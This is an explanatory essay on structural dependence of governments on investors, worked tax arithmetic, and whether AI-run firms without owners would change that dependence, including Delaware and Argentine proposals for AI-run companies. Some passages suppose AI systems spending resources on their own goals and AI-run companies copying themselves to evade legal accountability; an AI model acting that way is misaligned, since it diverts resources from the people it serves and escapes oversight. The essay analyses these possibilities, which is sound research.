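# Whether governments would depend on AI-run production that has no investing owner

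## How governments come to depend on private investors

Structural dependence is a government's need to keep investment going, which limits its policies even when nobody lobbies or threatens it. Political scientists and sociologists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to explain why elected left-wing governments so often abandoned programmes that business disliked. In a market economy, private people and companies decide how much to build and how many workers to hire. If a policy lowers the return they expect, they build and hire less, which leaves the government with less tax money and unhappier voters. Officials expect this, so they tend to avoid such policies.

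The argument assumes that an investor who owns a firm decides whether to put in more money based on the profit they expect. That assumption becomes doubtful if AI systems run production and no owner makes the decision. It is then unclear whether a government would still have to keep anyone content.

Suppose a government plans to raise its tax on profits from 25 to 35 percent. One of the factories it taxes makes batteries, and AI systems run it. They order the lithium, set the prices, schedule the machines and plan expansion. They have proposed a second production line that would cost €100 million and earn €10 million a year before tax. The factory has an ordinary shareholder, who can get 7 percent after tax by investing abroad. At the old rate, the line would return 7.5 percent after tax, so the shareholder would pay for it. At the new rate, it would return 6.5 percent, so the shareholder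 would invest abroad instead. The government hoped to collect an extra €1 million a year from the line, but it would lose the €2.5 million a year it would have collected at the old rate, along with the line's batteries and the construction jobs.

Without a shareholder, the AI systems still run the factory, but the profits stay in the firm and nobody has a right to take them out. Nobody compares a return of 6.5 percent with one of 7 percent. The classic argument does not readily show whether the firm would still build the line.

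### The mechanism in four steps

1. The government needs output, jobs and revenue.
2. People outside the government decide on future output, because they decide what to invest.
3. Their decision varies with the return they expect.
4. Officials foresee this and hold back from policies that would lower the return.

The sociologist Fred Block explained why governments need output in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977). Many of his fellow Marxists thought that the state served capitalists because capitalists controlled it, or because some far-sighted group among them understood what the system required. Block thought that capitalists knew their own businesses but doubted that they understood the needs of the whole system. The people who run the government, whom he called "state managers", are a separate group concerned with staying in power. When the economy shrinks, tax revenue falls, borrowing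 becomes harder, and the public turns against the government over unemployment and shortages. Officials face these pressures whatever they believe, so a socialist finance minister needs revenue as much as a conservative one does.

In a market system, a government cannot compel people to invest in industry or hire workers, so it has to make doing so worth their while. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982), as summarised by Farrelly (2007) in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Plenty of voters might like the idea, but no party does it, because mass unemployment and capital flight would follow. Lindblom called such consequences punishment, although no one decides to impose them. Each employer adjusts its own plans, and the government has to live with the combined effect.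 Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, describe the pressure as arising "automatically and apolitically" from separate decisions in thousands of firms. Lindblom concluded that no democracy has ever arisen without a market system, but that no society with a market system can be fully democratic.

In Block's account, investment responds to business confidence. An investor looks at wages and the size of the market for a product, and also forms a view of the general climate, such as whether taxes are likely to rise or whether the society is stable. Business confidence is the sum of those views across the economy. It is a crude gauge, since it rises when order returns after turmoil, however brutal the methods, and can fall in response to reforms that would help business in the long run. Investors only have to worry about their own profits for this to work, and nobody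 needs to understand politics.

Investors practice conditional withholding, in which they invest or produce less because a policy lowers the expected return, then resume when the policy changes. Resuming matters because officials would have nothing to gain by giving way if investment stayed down whatever the government did next.

Block traces what might happen to a reforming left-wing government, with Chile under Salvador Allende as one of the models. Speculators expect inflation and start selling the currency as soon as the election result is in. The government can calm them by promising orthodox policies. If it presses on with its reforms instead, businesses raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, the trade balance worsens and money leaves the country. The government responds by controlling prices, imports and foreign exchange. Domestic firms then fear for assets they can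 no longer move, and they stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short and the government falls, through a vote or a coup, after which confidence revives. Block accepts that some people do conspire against governments in this position, but thinks the conspiracies "basically superfluous" because investors looking after their own money are enough to produce this result.

Most governments never get that far, because officials can foresee the same scenario and hold back. This restraint is the hardest part of the mechanism to observe, since a finance ministry that shelves a tax for fear of hurting investment leaves behind no defeated bill and no slump. Hacker and Pierson similarly argue that scholars of legislation who study only the fight over a bill will miss the options that never reached the agenda, where business influence may have been greatest. Block expects officials also to go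 out of their way to help investment, for instance by running welfare programmes so that certain industries get cheap labour.

Investors constrain governments less during major wars and deep depressions. In a major war, Block argues, the state controls the movement of capital and military orders keep the factories busy, so investors lose their veto over government policy. In a deep depression, investment has already collapsed, so governments have little reason to fear losing it. Franklin Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 without the massive capital flight that would normally have followed, because investors saw nowhere safer to put their money.

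Lindblom's critics point out that rich market economies differ enormously in how they tax and regulate, so even if the market constrains governments, it must leave them a lot of room to choose. Hacker and Pierson accept this observation but keep the theory. They argue that the structural power of business varies with how believable the threat of disinvestment is and, above all, with how easily firms can move. Firms can leave Ohio more easily than they can leave the United States. They think this explains why American state governments did so little on social policy before the Depression, and why reform became possible once the decisions moved to the federal government.

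### Lobbying and capital strikes

Companies also influence governments directly, by donating to campaigns, sending lawyers to talk to the officials drafting a bill, or having an executive take a job in a ministry. Political scientists call this instrumental power. Block thinks it matters, but only as "the icing on the cake", because a government that never met a lobbyist would still need investment. Hacker and Pierson give it a larger role. They argue that fear of disinvestment can rule out an option but gives officials little guidance about which of the remaining options to choose or how to write the law, and that direct influence matters in those decisions.

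A capital strike is withheld investment across an industry or a whole economy. It may be coordinated, or it may be the sum of separate decisions, as in Block's scenario. In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) focus on deliberate strikes, in which businesses withhold investment while demanding policy changes. They studied the Obama administration and argue that market forces caused most of the 2008 investment slump, but that businesses could then offer to reinvest in exchange for concessions. Once officials have seen that happen, a threat may be enough. Young and colleagues think this helps explain why limits on bank size and higher capital requirements were dropped from the 2010 financial reform or ended up weaker in practice. The effect of such threats is hard to isolate because Wall Street was also a large source of campaign money, and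 other scholars attribute the outcome to that.

Public warnings fall somewhere between the two. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who warned before an election of a risk of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". Such a warning influences listeners only if they already believe that investors behave this way. The structural argument is about that behaviour, so it would apply to Sweden even if Wallenberg had said nothing.

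People could easily confuse an AI-run firm's lobbying with a government's dependence on its investment. A company with no owner could still hire lobbyists, or have its AI write persuasive letters to ministers, and it might get its way even if the government didn't depend on its investment at all. A government could also depend heavily on AI-run factories whose managers, human or otherwise, never contact it.

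### How strong the constraint is

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested the argument on data from 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984, four years after Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein had formalized it. If governments depend on investors, they should tax business less when investment is low. Swank found that corporate tax burdens did fall where business investment was low, and fell further during economic crises, when governments also cut personal income taxes. But the response was relatively small and depended on the political context. Swank concluded that governments have choices, and that some may cut corporate taxes as part of a mix of policies that also serves their core voters.

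The constraint Swank found is much weaker than the word "prison" implies, but the test may understate it. The test detects governments reacting to investment that was already low, so it would miss a government that never raised the tax because it feared what investors would do.

*Downward Revision of Investment Decisions after Corporate Tax Hikes* (Link, Menkhoff and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on whether investment varies with expected returns. It examines 1,443 rises in local business tax in 802 West German municipalities between 1980 and 2018. Each municipality sets its own rate every year, and councils usually announce the new rate in December. In a survey every autumn, manufacturing firms report how much they plan to invest the following year, and they later report how much they did invest. Firms therefore usually report their plans before they learn of a tax rise, and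 the gap between planned and actual investment shows how they changed their investment afterwards.

For each percentage point of extra tax, investment fell by 2.3 to 3.8 percent relative to plan, depending on the statistical specification. The share of firms that invested less than they had planned went up by about 3 percentage points after a tax rise, though even in years without one, 54 percent of firms fell short of their plans. The average rise was only 0.92 points, so a typical one reduced investment by 2 to 3.5 percent. Applying the estimate to the ten-point rise in the battery example gives a fall of roughly a quarter to two fifths, but this is little better than a guess because the German rises were so small. An OECD working paper, *How does corporate taxation affect business investment?*, finds that the response to tax differs significantly across firms, kinds of asset and tax designs.

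Block expected the investors' veto to weaken in a serious depression. In Germany, however, Link and colleagues find that a tax increase raises the share of firms cutting their investment plans by twice as much during a recession, and Swank's finding about crises is consistent with this. Block and these studies may both be right if an ordinary downturn makes investors more nervous, while a collapse on the scale of the 1930s leaves them with little investment to withhold. Still, the two studies suggest that bad times tighten the constraint on governments.

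Investors respond to policy, but officials do not always hold back from raising taxes as a result. In the same data, municipalities were about ten times more likely to raise their tax than to lower it, and the median one raised it three times in the period. They did so even though German town councils have as much reason as any government to fear losing investors, since their jurisdictions are small and a firm can move to the next town.

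Investors can also change how much they invest because they expect a policy that is not yet in force. This is called an anticipation effect, and elections are an obvious place to look for one. *Partisan Shocks and Financial Markets* compares close results among 758 national elections since 1945 and finds that victories for the left cause substantial short-term falls in share prices, while government bond markets hardly react. Stock market speculators thus seem to behave as Block describes, but people who lend to governments react less than his scenario requires. Share prices are only indirect evidence about investment. Fetzer and Yotzov (2023) offer more direct evidence, using the gap between election results and polls to measure surprise. Each percentage point of surprise is associated with economic growth 0.37 percentage points lower a year later, and the effect appears to come mainly through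 policy uncertainty and weaker growth in investment. Their average includes surprises in every political direction, so investors may be reacting in large part to uncertainty about what comes next.

None of this research separates the owner from the firm, a distinction that has not mattered until now. Most respondents to the German survey are senior staff in firms' controlling departments. They report what the firm planned and did, but their answers cannot show whether the cut came from a shareholder who wanted a better return, a manager following a rule about minimum returns, or a shortage of cash. Link and colleagues list sensitivity to cash flow among the possible reasons why the recession effect is larger, and a firm without cash will cut back whether or not it has an owner.

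### AI-run production and the investing owner

Production is AI-run if AI systems make the operating decisions, whoever owns the assets, so the battery factory is an example both before and after its shareholder disappears. An investing owner is a person or body that has a right to a firm's profits and chooses whether to put more money in or take it out. A salaried manager who chooses where the money goes but has no right to the profits is not an investing owner, and neither is a child who has a right to profits through a trust fund but doesn't make the investment decisions. An ownerless firm is one in which nobody has a right to take the profits out.

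Handing operating decisions to AI does not by itself remove the investing owner. A shareholder whose factory runs without human managers can still respond to taxes by moving money abroad, so the four steps still hold. They fail only if the investing owner is also removed, and even then three things might take the owner's place: people who still stand behind the firm, the target that the AI pursues, or a fall in output that nobody decides on.

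## The formal argument, with and without an owner

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) formally modeled owners' choice between consuming profits and investing them. They asked how far a government could shift consumption from owners to wage earners before investment fell. They found that the right taxes, once in place, allow almost any division of consumption while private investment continues, so in that sense the theory of structural dependence is false. But the same taxes do reduce investment if people expect them before they take effect.

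The simplest tax that gives both results is a tax on uninvested profits. Owners pay it on profits they take out to spend, but not on profits they put back into the firm.

### A steady tax

Call the tax rate t and the yearly return on investment r. An owner who takes out a dollar of profit pays the tax and keeps 1 − t, so leaving the dollar in the firm costs the owner only 1 − t. A year later the dollar has grown to 1 + r. If the owner takes it all out then, (1 − t)(1 + r) remains after tax. The owner's return is therefore

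(1 − t)(1 + r) / (1 − t) − 1 = r

and the tax rate has dropped out. With r at 10 percent and a 20 percent tax, the owner gives up $0.80 and gets back $0.88. With a 60 percent tax, the owner gives up $0.40 and gets back $0.44. The return is 10 percent in both cases. The higher tax makes the owner poorer, but it raises the price of spending now and spending later by the same proportion, so waiting is as worthwhile as before.

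Economists knew this result long before political scientists used it. In 1948, Cary Brown analysed a version in which a firm pays tax on its revenue but deducts the full cost of an investment at once. *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation* (Howitt and Sinn, 1989) compares the tax authority under such a system to a "fair, dormant partner". At a 20 percent tax rate, the state in effect pays a fifth of the price of every machine and later collects a fifth of what the machine earns.

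Estonia has a tax close to this one. Companies there owe corporate income tax only when they distribute profits, according to *Corporate* (2025), a tax guide from the accounting firm PwC. The match isn't exact, since an Estonian company also pays nothing on profits it leaves in the bank. Most countries tax corporate profits whether or not the firm reinvests them. Germany's local business tax does too, so the cuts in investment that Link and colleagues found there do not contradict Przeworski and Wallerstein.

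New firms are an exception to the steady-tax result. Korinek and Stiglitz (2009), in *Dividend taxation and intertemporal tax arbitrage*, apply the same algebra to a tax on dividends and point out that the result holds only for firms that invest their own profits. Someone who buys newly issued shares gets no tax saving on the money invested but still pays tax on what comes out. At a tax rate of 20 percent and a return of 10 percent, that investor puts in $1.00 and gets back $0.88 after tax. They expect little effect on total investment, because firms that can finance themselves do most of it.

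### An expected rise

Now suppose the government announces that the tax on uninvested profits will rise from 20 to 40 percent next year. A dollar invested today still costs the owner $0.80, but next year's $1.10 will leave $0.66 after tax, a loss of 17.5 percent. To give the owner the usual 10 percent, a project would have to earn almost 47 percent before tax. Owners therefore take their profits out while the rate is low and wait to invest. Once the new rate is in force, a dollar invested costs them $0.60 and pays back $0.66. The return is 10 percent again, so they resume investing.

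The tax does damage only between its announcement and its start, so all of the damage comes from the anticipation effect. The same effect helps explain why the trouble in Fred Block's scenario begins with the election result, before the new government has passed anything.

The size of the effect depends on how soon owners want their money. The rise takes a quarter of what they eventually receive, but only once. An owner who leaves the dollar in the firm for ten years earns 6.9 percent a year despite the rise, and one who leaves it for twenty years earns 8.4 percent. If both require 7 percent, only the twenty-year owner invests, while the other waits.

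Small tax rises can matter too when the horizon is short. Estonia's rate went from 20 to 22 percent in 2025, and the rate that applies depends on the payout date, as EY's *Estonia* explains. For an owner planning to take the money out a year later, that rise would have cut a 10 percent return to 7.25 percent.

American companies had a similar reason to hurry in 2004. Congress had cut the top tax rate on dividends to 15 percent the year before, and John Kerry, then running against President Bush, was among those calling for an early repeal of the cut. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that this prospect made large payouts worthwhile, citing Microsoft's $32 billion special dividend as an example. Paying a special dividend doesn't itself cancel any investment, but in their model firms can't raise new money instantly, so a firm that has paid out its cash has less to invest when an opportunity comes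 along.

Expectations can also push investment up. In the same model, two parties alternate in office, and investment is higher under the social democrats, who set the higher dividend tax. Firms expect the tax to be cut when that party loses power, so they hold on to their cash until then and have more to invest. *Investment Tax Incentives and Frequent Tax Reforms* (1988), a study of American tax changes between 1953 and 1986, finds that companies had a strong incentive to invest in 1986 because they expected tax breaks for investment to shrink. It also finds that such expectations matter much only where firms can speed up or delay projects cheaply.

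A government could try to avoid the problem by acting without warning, and Howitt and Sinn favour quick reforms over gradual ones for this reason. But parliaments debate taxes in public, and a successful surprise gives investors grounds to expect another. Hemel (2024) notes in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that at the end of history, when people have made all their saving decisions, a 100 percent tax on capital could no longer discourage saving. Real governments always have past savings they could tax and future savings they would like people to make.

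### The same taxes without an owner

The calculations below illustrate what happens when nobody has a right to take the profits out, and are not a published result. They keep the return of 10 percent and assume that the AI managers reinvest everything the firm has left after tax.

This firm invests all its profits, so it owes nothing under a tax on uninvested profits. Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax still doesn't affect how much the firm invests, whether the rate is 20 percent or 90 percent. But the government collects revenue from the tax only when an owner takes profits out of the firm. Since no one does so here, the government has nothing to redistribute.

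Announcing a rise in that tax doesn't change the ownerless firm's investment either. The owner in the earlier example held back investment because $0.80 to spend today was better than $0.66 next year. Nobody in the ownerless firm can spend the $0.80, so its managers have no reason to hold back.

To collect anything, the government has to tax all profits, including those the firm reinvests. Suppose it raises this tax from 20 to 40 percent, so the return after tax falls from 8 percent to 6 percent. An owner who requires 7 percent then stops investing. The ownerless firm keeps investing but has less money to invest, so its growth slows from 8 to 6 percent a year. After 20 years it has 3.2 times its starting capital instead of 4.7 times.

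Announcing this tax rise in advance also has no effect on the ownerless firm. It will have less to reinvest once the tax goes up, but until then its managers still have no better use for the money than buying another machine.

Both firms invest less after the rise, but the firm with an owner cuts its investment by much more. For every $100 of capital, each firm earns $10 a year. At the old rate, the government takes $2 and the firm invests $8. At the new rate, the government takes $4 and the ownerless firm invests the remaining $6. Its investment falls by the $2 that the government gains, so the government could make up the loss by investing that $2 itself. The owned firm's investment falls from $8 to zero, and the owner takes out the remaining $6 to spend.

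The 40 percent tax also raises more revenue than the 20 percent tax for much longer if the firm has no owner. If the owner stops investing, the firm stays the same size, and after about nine years the 40 percent tax brings in less each year than the lower tax would have. Without an owner, this takes about 37 years. A finance minister who looks only as far as the next election or two might see almost no reason to keep the lower rate.

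*Structural Dependence* (1994), a note on redistribution when capital can move between countries, contrasts two ways of modelling investors. Neoclassical economists assume that investors ultimately care about consumption. Marxian economists treat investment mainly as a result of how much capital built up in the previous period, and the ownerless firm fits that assumption better than most human owners do. Real firms without owners may not reinvest this way, but one that did would not make the choice between consuming and investing on which Przeworski and Wallerstein's result depends.

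### A second country

In the earlier example, the battery factory's shareholder responded to the higher tax by investing money abroad rather than spending it, and an ownerless firm can do the same.

Suppose a neighbouring country offers the same 10 percent return before tax and taxes all profits at 20 percent, while the home country taxes them at 40 percent. Capital then grows at 8 percent a year abroad and 6 percent at home. If the AI managers are trying to make the firm grow, they will build every new factory abroad. They will do this even if nobody wants the profits, because they only need to compare the two growth rates.

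This example follows a firm that starts with $100 million of capital, all at home, over 20 years. Its factories stay where they are, but it can invest new profits in either country.

| Home tax on all profits | Firm | Capital at home | Capital abroad | Yearly tax paid at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reinvests everything at home | $466 million | None | $9.3 million |
| 40% | Ownerless, cannot invest abroad | $321 million | None | $12.8 million |
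| 40% | Owner stops investing and spends the profits | $100 million | None | $4 million |
| 40% | Ownerless, can invest abroad | $100 million | $275 million | $4 million |

The last two rows are identical for the home government. It gets no new factories and the same $4 million a year whether an owner spends the profits or AI managers build abroad. The managers would also bring new investment back if the home tax fell below the neighbour's, so from the home country's point of view this is conditional withholding. Removing the owner ends the choice between consuming and investing, but the managers can still choose where to invest.

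Removing the owner may even make that choice more sensitive to tax. An owner might stay for family or political reasons, or accept a slightly lower return to avoid the trouble of moving. Managers who maximise growth and face no moving costs would leave over a difference of one percentage point.

The anticipation effect also returns when the firm can choose where to build. Suppose the home tax is 20 percent this year and will be 40 percent from next year, while the neighbour's stays at 25 percent. Home offers the better after-tax return this year, 8 percent against 7.5 percent. But a factory built at home will earn 6 percent for most of its life, so managers who look ahead will build abroad now. Announcing a future tax has no effect on the ownerless firm only if the firm cannot build elsewhere or can move its machines freely from year to year.

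At first sight this conflicts with what Przeworski and Wallerstein found when they later studied open economies. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) were unconvinced by a common explanation that most rich countries had cut taxes on corporate profits and top incomes since 1975 because capital had become more mobile. They showed that mobility tightens the constraint on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. As long as taxes are stable, a government can raise substantial revenue from uninvested profits without losing investment, even if owners are free to invest elsewhere.

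A version of the earlier arithmetic shows how an owner can have no reason to move capital to a country with a lower tax rate. Suppose the home country taxes uninvested profits at 40 percent and the neighbour at 20 percent, both rates are permanent, and both countries let firms deduct investment at once. An owner who leaves a dollar of profit in the firm at home gives up $0.60 after tax and gets back $0.66 a year later. If the owner takes the $0.60 abroad instead, it pays for $0.75 of machinery, because the deduction there covers a fifth of the cost. After a year the $0.75 has grown 10 percent to $0.825, which leaves $0.66 after the neighbour's tax. The neighbour taxes the returns less, but its deduction also covers less of the purchase.

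An expected rise upsets this balance. If the home rate is 20 percent now and will be 40 percent next year, the owner can take out $0.80 today and turn it into $0.88 abroad, compared with $0.66 at home. Even a patient owner would move the money. In a closed economy, someone investing for twenty years might accept the 8.4 percent a year they could still earn at home after the rise, but with open borders they can earn 10 percent abroad.

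Wallerstein and Przeworski's solution therefore relies on an owner who will eventually withdraw the profits and pay tax on them. An ownerless firm owes nothing under a tax on uninvested profits in either country, so the tax neither drives it away nor raises revenue from it. To raise revenue, the government must tax the profits that the firm reinvests, and then a lower rate in the other country draws investment away even if nobody expects any rate to change. With open borders and stable taxes, a government could find it harder to tax an ownerless firm than one with a shareholder.

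Two things weaken this conclusion. First, production is more profitable in some places than in others. If cheap electricity lets a factory earn 12 percent at home against 10 percent abroad, the home government can tax profits at up to a third before growth at home falls below the neighbour's 8 percent. Second, firms can move profits abroad on paper while the factory stays put. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (Cui 2023) describes how multinationals that do this can go on investing in high-tax countries. The government then keeps the output and the jobs and loses mainly the revenue. AI managers could presumably shift profits in the same way, so some of the investment that the table places abroad might stay at home.

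### Which results depend on the assumptions

*Structural Dependence* calls Przeworski and Wallerstein's model "very sensitive to a set of restrictive assumptions". The illustrations above also depend on strong assumptions, namely a fixed return of 10 percent, no borrowing and no depreciation.

The 20-year figures assume a fixed return, but the steady-tax result doesn't, since the tax rate cancels whatever the return is. Firms normally take their best projects first, so the return falls as they expand. An owner who requires 7 percent after tax needs 8.75 percent before tax at the 20 percent rate and 11.7 percent at the 40 percent rate, so raising the tax from 20 to 40 percent would stop only the projects that return between those two figures. The ownerless firm might instead invest too much. With nobody to hand the money to, its managers could go on to projects that earn 2 percent, then 1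 percent, wasting capital that an owner would have taken out and put to better use.

Borrowing matters most for the anticipation effect, where its role depends on the design of the tax. Suppose the announced rise from 20 to 40 percent applies to a tax on dividends. The owner can take out the dollar now and keep $0.80, while the firm borrows a dollar at 10 percent to pay for the machine. Next year the machine brings in $1.10 and the firm repays $1.10, which leaves no profit to tax at the higher rate, so the investment goes ahead. In Howitt and Sinn's full model, too, firms that expect a higher dividend tax pay out their profits and borrow, and the tax changes how they finance investment but not how much they invest.

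They get a different result for a tax on revenue that lets the firm deduct investment immediately but not interest. The deduction covers part of the machine's price, so the firm needs to borrow only $0.80. Next year it owes the lender $0.88 but has only $0.66 left after tax. It drops the project regardless of how it would finance it. Neither tax affects investment if the rate is constant, so the two differ only when people expect the rate to change.

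An ownerless firm that can borrow can invest more than its own profits. If it can deduct interest and borrows at 7 percent to earn 10 percent, it keeps 1.8 cents on each borrowed dollar after a 40 percent tax. Its growth would then depend less on the tax and more on how much lenders, who have their own return to protect, were willing to lend.

Depreciation makes the owner's withdrawal more serious. In the table, machines never wear out, so the firm whose owner stops investing stays at $100 million. If its capital wore out at 5 percent a year and the owner replaced none of it, only $36 million would remain after 20 years. The ownerless firm's growth rates still hold if the 10 percent is measured after replacing worn-out machines and the tax applies only to that remainder.

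### Taxing AI systems that use their own output

So far we have assumed that the AI managers put every dollar back into production. They might also use resources for their own purposes, which would neither build factories that benefit others nor feed anyone. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask how a government should tax an economy where AIs do this.

Korinek and Lockwood begin with an economy in which machines do all the work but people still own the capital and spend the income. In theory, a constant tax on consumption can then redistribute almost everything without discouraging saving, though evasion and administrative costs would limit this in practice. This is close to Przeworski and Wallerstein's steady-tax result in a world without wages. This no longer works if humans never consume most of the output. Korinek and Lockwood think this could happen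 because a few owners already have all they could want and reinvest the rest, or because AI systems accumulate resources for their own ends.

In their model of that later stage, a single AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it spends a share of output on its own goals, the government taxes what is left, and the remainder becomes next year's capital. People live entirely on the tax revenue. The AI entity knows the tax rate and chooses its spending to best achieve its goals over time.

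The AI spends the same share of output whatever the tax rate. A higher tax makes saving less rewarding, which is a reason to spend more now, but it also leaves the AI with less in the future, which is a reason to save more. Under the logarithmic objective that Korinek and Lockwood assume, these two effects cancel exactly. An AI with a different objective might well respond to the tax. Although the AI in their model doesn't hold back investment, a higher tax still slows growth, as in the ownerless firm above, because it leaves less capital to build on.

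The government then has to decide how much to take now and how much to leave invested. If it takes too much, the capital that provides later income grows too slowly, and if it takes too little, people go without now for future income they may not value that highly. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent a year. The best tax rate does not depend on how productive the AI is or how much the AI itself discounts the future.

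The 4 percent tax applies to the whole stock of capital as well as to the year's profit, so its rate is not directly comparable with those of the profit taxes above. If an AI entity starts the year with $100 of capital and has $110 after its own spending, the tax takes $4.40. That is 44 percent of the $10 gain, and the capital grows by 5.6 percent instead of 10. Korinek and Lockwood also try a case in which people are less willing to shift consumption from one year to another and capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax. The best rate is then about 11 percent of the total, which takes close to two-thirds of the gain.

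A government in this position would still need investment to continue and would still limit its taxes for that reason, so it fits the definition of structural dependence. But the limit comes from how much its own citizens care about later years, not from anyone withholding investment. A less patient government would set a higher tax. If it discounted the future at 9 percent, it would take $9.90 of that $10 gain and the capital would barely grow.

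Korinek and Lockwood's model assumes a constant tax and a single country, so it leaves out both the anticipation effect and the choice of where to build. If the AI entity could build in a neighbouring country with a lower tax, the home government might be unable to collect tax at the rate that suited its population.

Existing corporate taxes would also need changes before they could serve as a harvesting tax. Companies can deduct depreciation and interest, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that these deductions together roughly exempt the normal return on capital, the return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile. A harvesting tax would have to reach that return. Profits above the normal return, such as monopoly profits, could in principle be taxed at nearly 100 percent without affecting investment, though tax authorities struggle to identify them.

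A government could instead tax what the AI uses for its own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood assume that governments can't do this, but note that it would be the better tax if they could. Estonia already taxes companies on expenses unrelated to their business, according to EY. A tax inspector can usually recognise a director's holiday as a personal expense, but it would be much harder to tell whether an AI firm's new data centre was a business cost or something the AI wanted for itself.

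The model can also describe a non-profit AI firm that works for people's benefit. The firm would spend nothing on goals of its own. Each year it would hand over about 4 percent of its resources for people to consume, and it would reinvest the rest. People would get their income without a tax, provided someone could make the firm keep paying.

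## Who would own an AI-run firm under the legal forms proposed

An AI agent called Luna already chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff at a small shop in San Francisco (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The shop needed no special company law to open in April, because software can make a firm's decisions while people remain legally in charge. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, still requires a corporation's directors to be human. Several proposals would loosen such rules, but they differ on whether a human remains the owner.

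Whether a company has an investing owner depends on who receives the profits, who can put money in or take it out, and who can replace the AI. The power to replace the AI matters because managers who fear losing their position may pay out profits they would rather keep.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a June draft, would create a type of company with an AI agent as its manager. Each company would have exactly one "member", who could be a person or a Delaware business. The member would have a right to the profits and to whatever is left when the company closes. Either the member or the AI could decide to pay profits out. The member would also pick the AI and could change its training and abilities. If the company was left without an AI, the member would have 30 days to appoint a new one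 and would have to run the business in the meantime.

If the battery factory took this form, its shareholder would become the member and little else would change. After the tax on profits rises from 25 to 35 percent, the AI might still plan to build the second production line, but the member could take the cash out first and invest it abroad at 7 percent.

The draft limits what the member can withdraw. The company must hold cash at least equal to a minimum set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its debts by at least the same amount. The member can't take out profits if that would put the company below either limit, and must add money if losses do so, which an ordinary shareholder never has to do. But these rules protect creditors. They don't require anyone to fund growth, and the member can get even the minimum back by closing the company and settling its debts.

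The AI can't end up with the company by outlasting its owner, because a company with no member must close. Members automatically lose their position if they die, go bankrupt or, in the case of a business, dissolve. Closing means selling or transferring the company's assets, paying its creditors and handing over the rest. The company may keep trading for a while if that fetches a better price, so a profitable factory would probably be sold rather than shut down. The draft doesn't let founders override the closure rule in the company's internal agreement.

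The draft restricts only who can be an AI company's direct member, though. That member can't be another AI company, but it can be a trust or an ordinary limited liability company. If software made the member's decisions and nobody owned the member, the factory would have an investing owner in law, but no human would ultimately own or control it.

Delaware would tax the company as a partnership, so the member would normally owe tax on the profits whether or not the company pays them out. This works only while the company has a member to tax.

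Few companies would build factories under this law at first, since it sets up a trial. Each test can last at most 24 months, and the whole act expires after 36 unless the legislature extends it. On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that the bill was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, wrote in December that the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass. It has also attracted attention in Washington, where James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents in October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

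If the company has the minimum capital, the member isn't liable for harm the AI causes, except in cases such as fraud or business outside the company's stated purpose. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that such capital requirements lose their effect with AI (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He says new AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them and put very little money in each. Delaware's minimum has this weakness because it applies to each company separately, although a state committee would have to approve each application during the trial.

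The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the plan more fundamentally in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026). American companies have gained many of the rights of persons over the past few centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel argues that an AI running a company would in effect acquire all of these rights. That would increase the AI's direct influence on politicians, but it wouldn't make a government more dependent on the AI's investment.

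### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei's government has sent Argentina's Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that such a company could sign contracts and hold assets, and that it could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. If it had shareholders, it would have investing owners like any other company. It would be an ownerless firm if it had no shareholders and its founding documents didn't promise the profits to anyone else.

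The most autonomous version is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as software on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). Even this version would need two people. A representative would sign anything that legally requires a person's signature, and a promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at the time of its formation.

Neither the promoter nor the representative is an investing owner, because neither role in itself brings a right to the profits. The promoter risks a loss and would presumably want a fee for it. A policy that raised this risk could deter promoters, so fewer companies would form. To a government, that would look like withheld investment, but it affects only companies that don't exist yet. Once a company is running, the promoter has no money in it to withdraw. The representative could delay a land purchase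 by refusing to sign, but wouldn't earn more if the land turned out to be a good investment.

Critics of legal personhood for AI doubt that AI-run companies can be held to their obligations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that personhood is useful to others because courts can enforce consequences against a person who breaks the law, but nobody can jail an AI. The unlimited liability of Argentina's promoter partly addresses this, but it covers the company's formation and not necessarily what the company does ten years later.

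### A-corps

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. When AI agents copy themselves, cause damage and disappear, it is hard for courts to establish which agent did it or whose it was, and the A-corp is designed to solve this problem. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The human owner would first give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions to other AIs. Owners would have to be identifiable people, so a court could trace any of the company's actions back to them.

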